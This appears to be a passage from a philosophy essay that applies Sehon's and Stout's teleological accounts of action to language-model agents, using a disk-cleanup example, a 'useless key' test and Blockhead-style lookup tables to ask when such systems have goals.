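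A language-model agent is harder to classify. It can pursue many connected goals in one task, but another instance of the same model may pursue incompatible goals for someone else. It is also unclear whether free disk space has value for the system or only for the administrator. Sehon thinks that goal-directedness comes in degrees, so he could call such a system an agent to a limited extent.

An interpreter who prefers the most rational reading of a language model's output could find purposes in it too easily. Models learn from human writing, so much of what they write makes sense to people whether or not it serves a goal. The useless key example is a good safeguard because in that case the assigned goal and a trained association can favour different moves.

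A lookup table like Blockhead's is a harder case. Suppose an engineer replaces the disk-space system with a table listing the command it would have written in response to each possible text. The table gives the same result under every variation, so Sehon's method would assign it the same goals, including whatever complex pattern of goals had made the original look like an agent. A causal theorist can object that nothing in the table represents free space and causes the command.

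Nobody could build such a lookup table. For a listing of 100 folders, each either disposable or needed, it would have to cover 2^100 situations, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A system of ordinary size that chooses well among new sets of folders must therefore be doing something other than looking up stored answers. This makes the lookup table a better objection to the teleological account of what action is than to the use of that account in testing real systems.

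A teleologist might say that the goals belong to whoever filled in the table. Sehon cannot give this reply, because he treats whether a behavior is an action as independent of its causal history. Stout (1991) could give it more easily. In *The Teleological Explanation of Action*, he also explains actions teleologically, but he takes an action to be the result of a causal process that adapts its results to whatever is rational. Retrieving an entry from a fixed table does not obviously adapt anything, since the engineer did the adapting in advance. On Stout's view, researchers would therefore have a reason to look inside a system. They would still have to say which causal processes adapt their results in the relevant sense, which is close to the question about "the right way".
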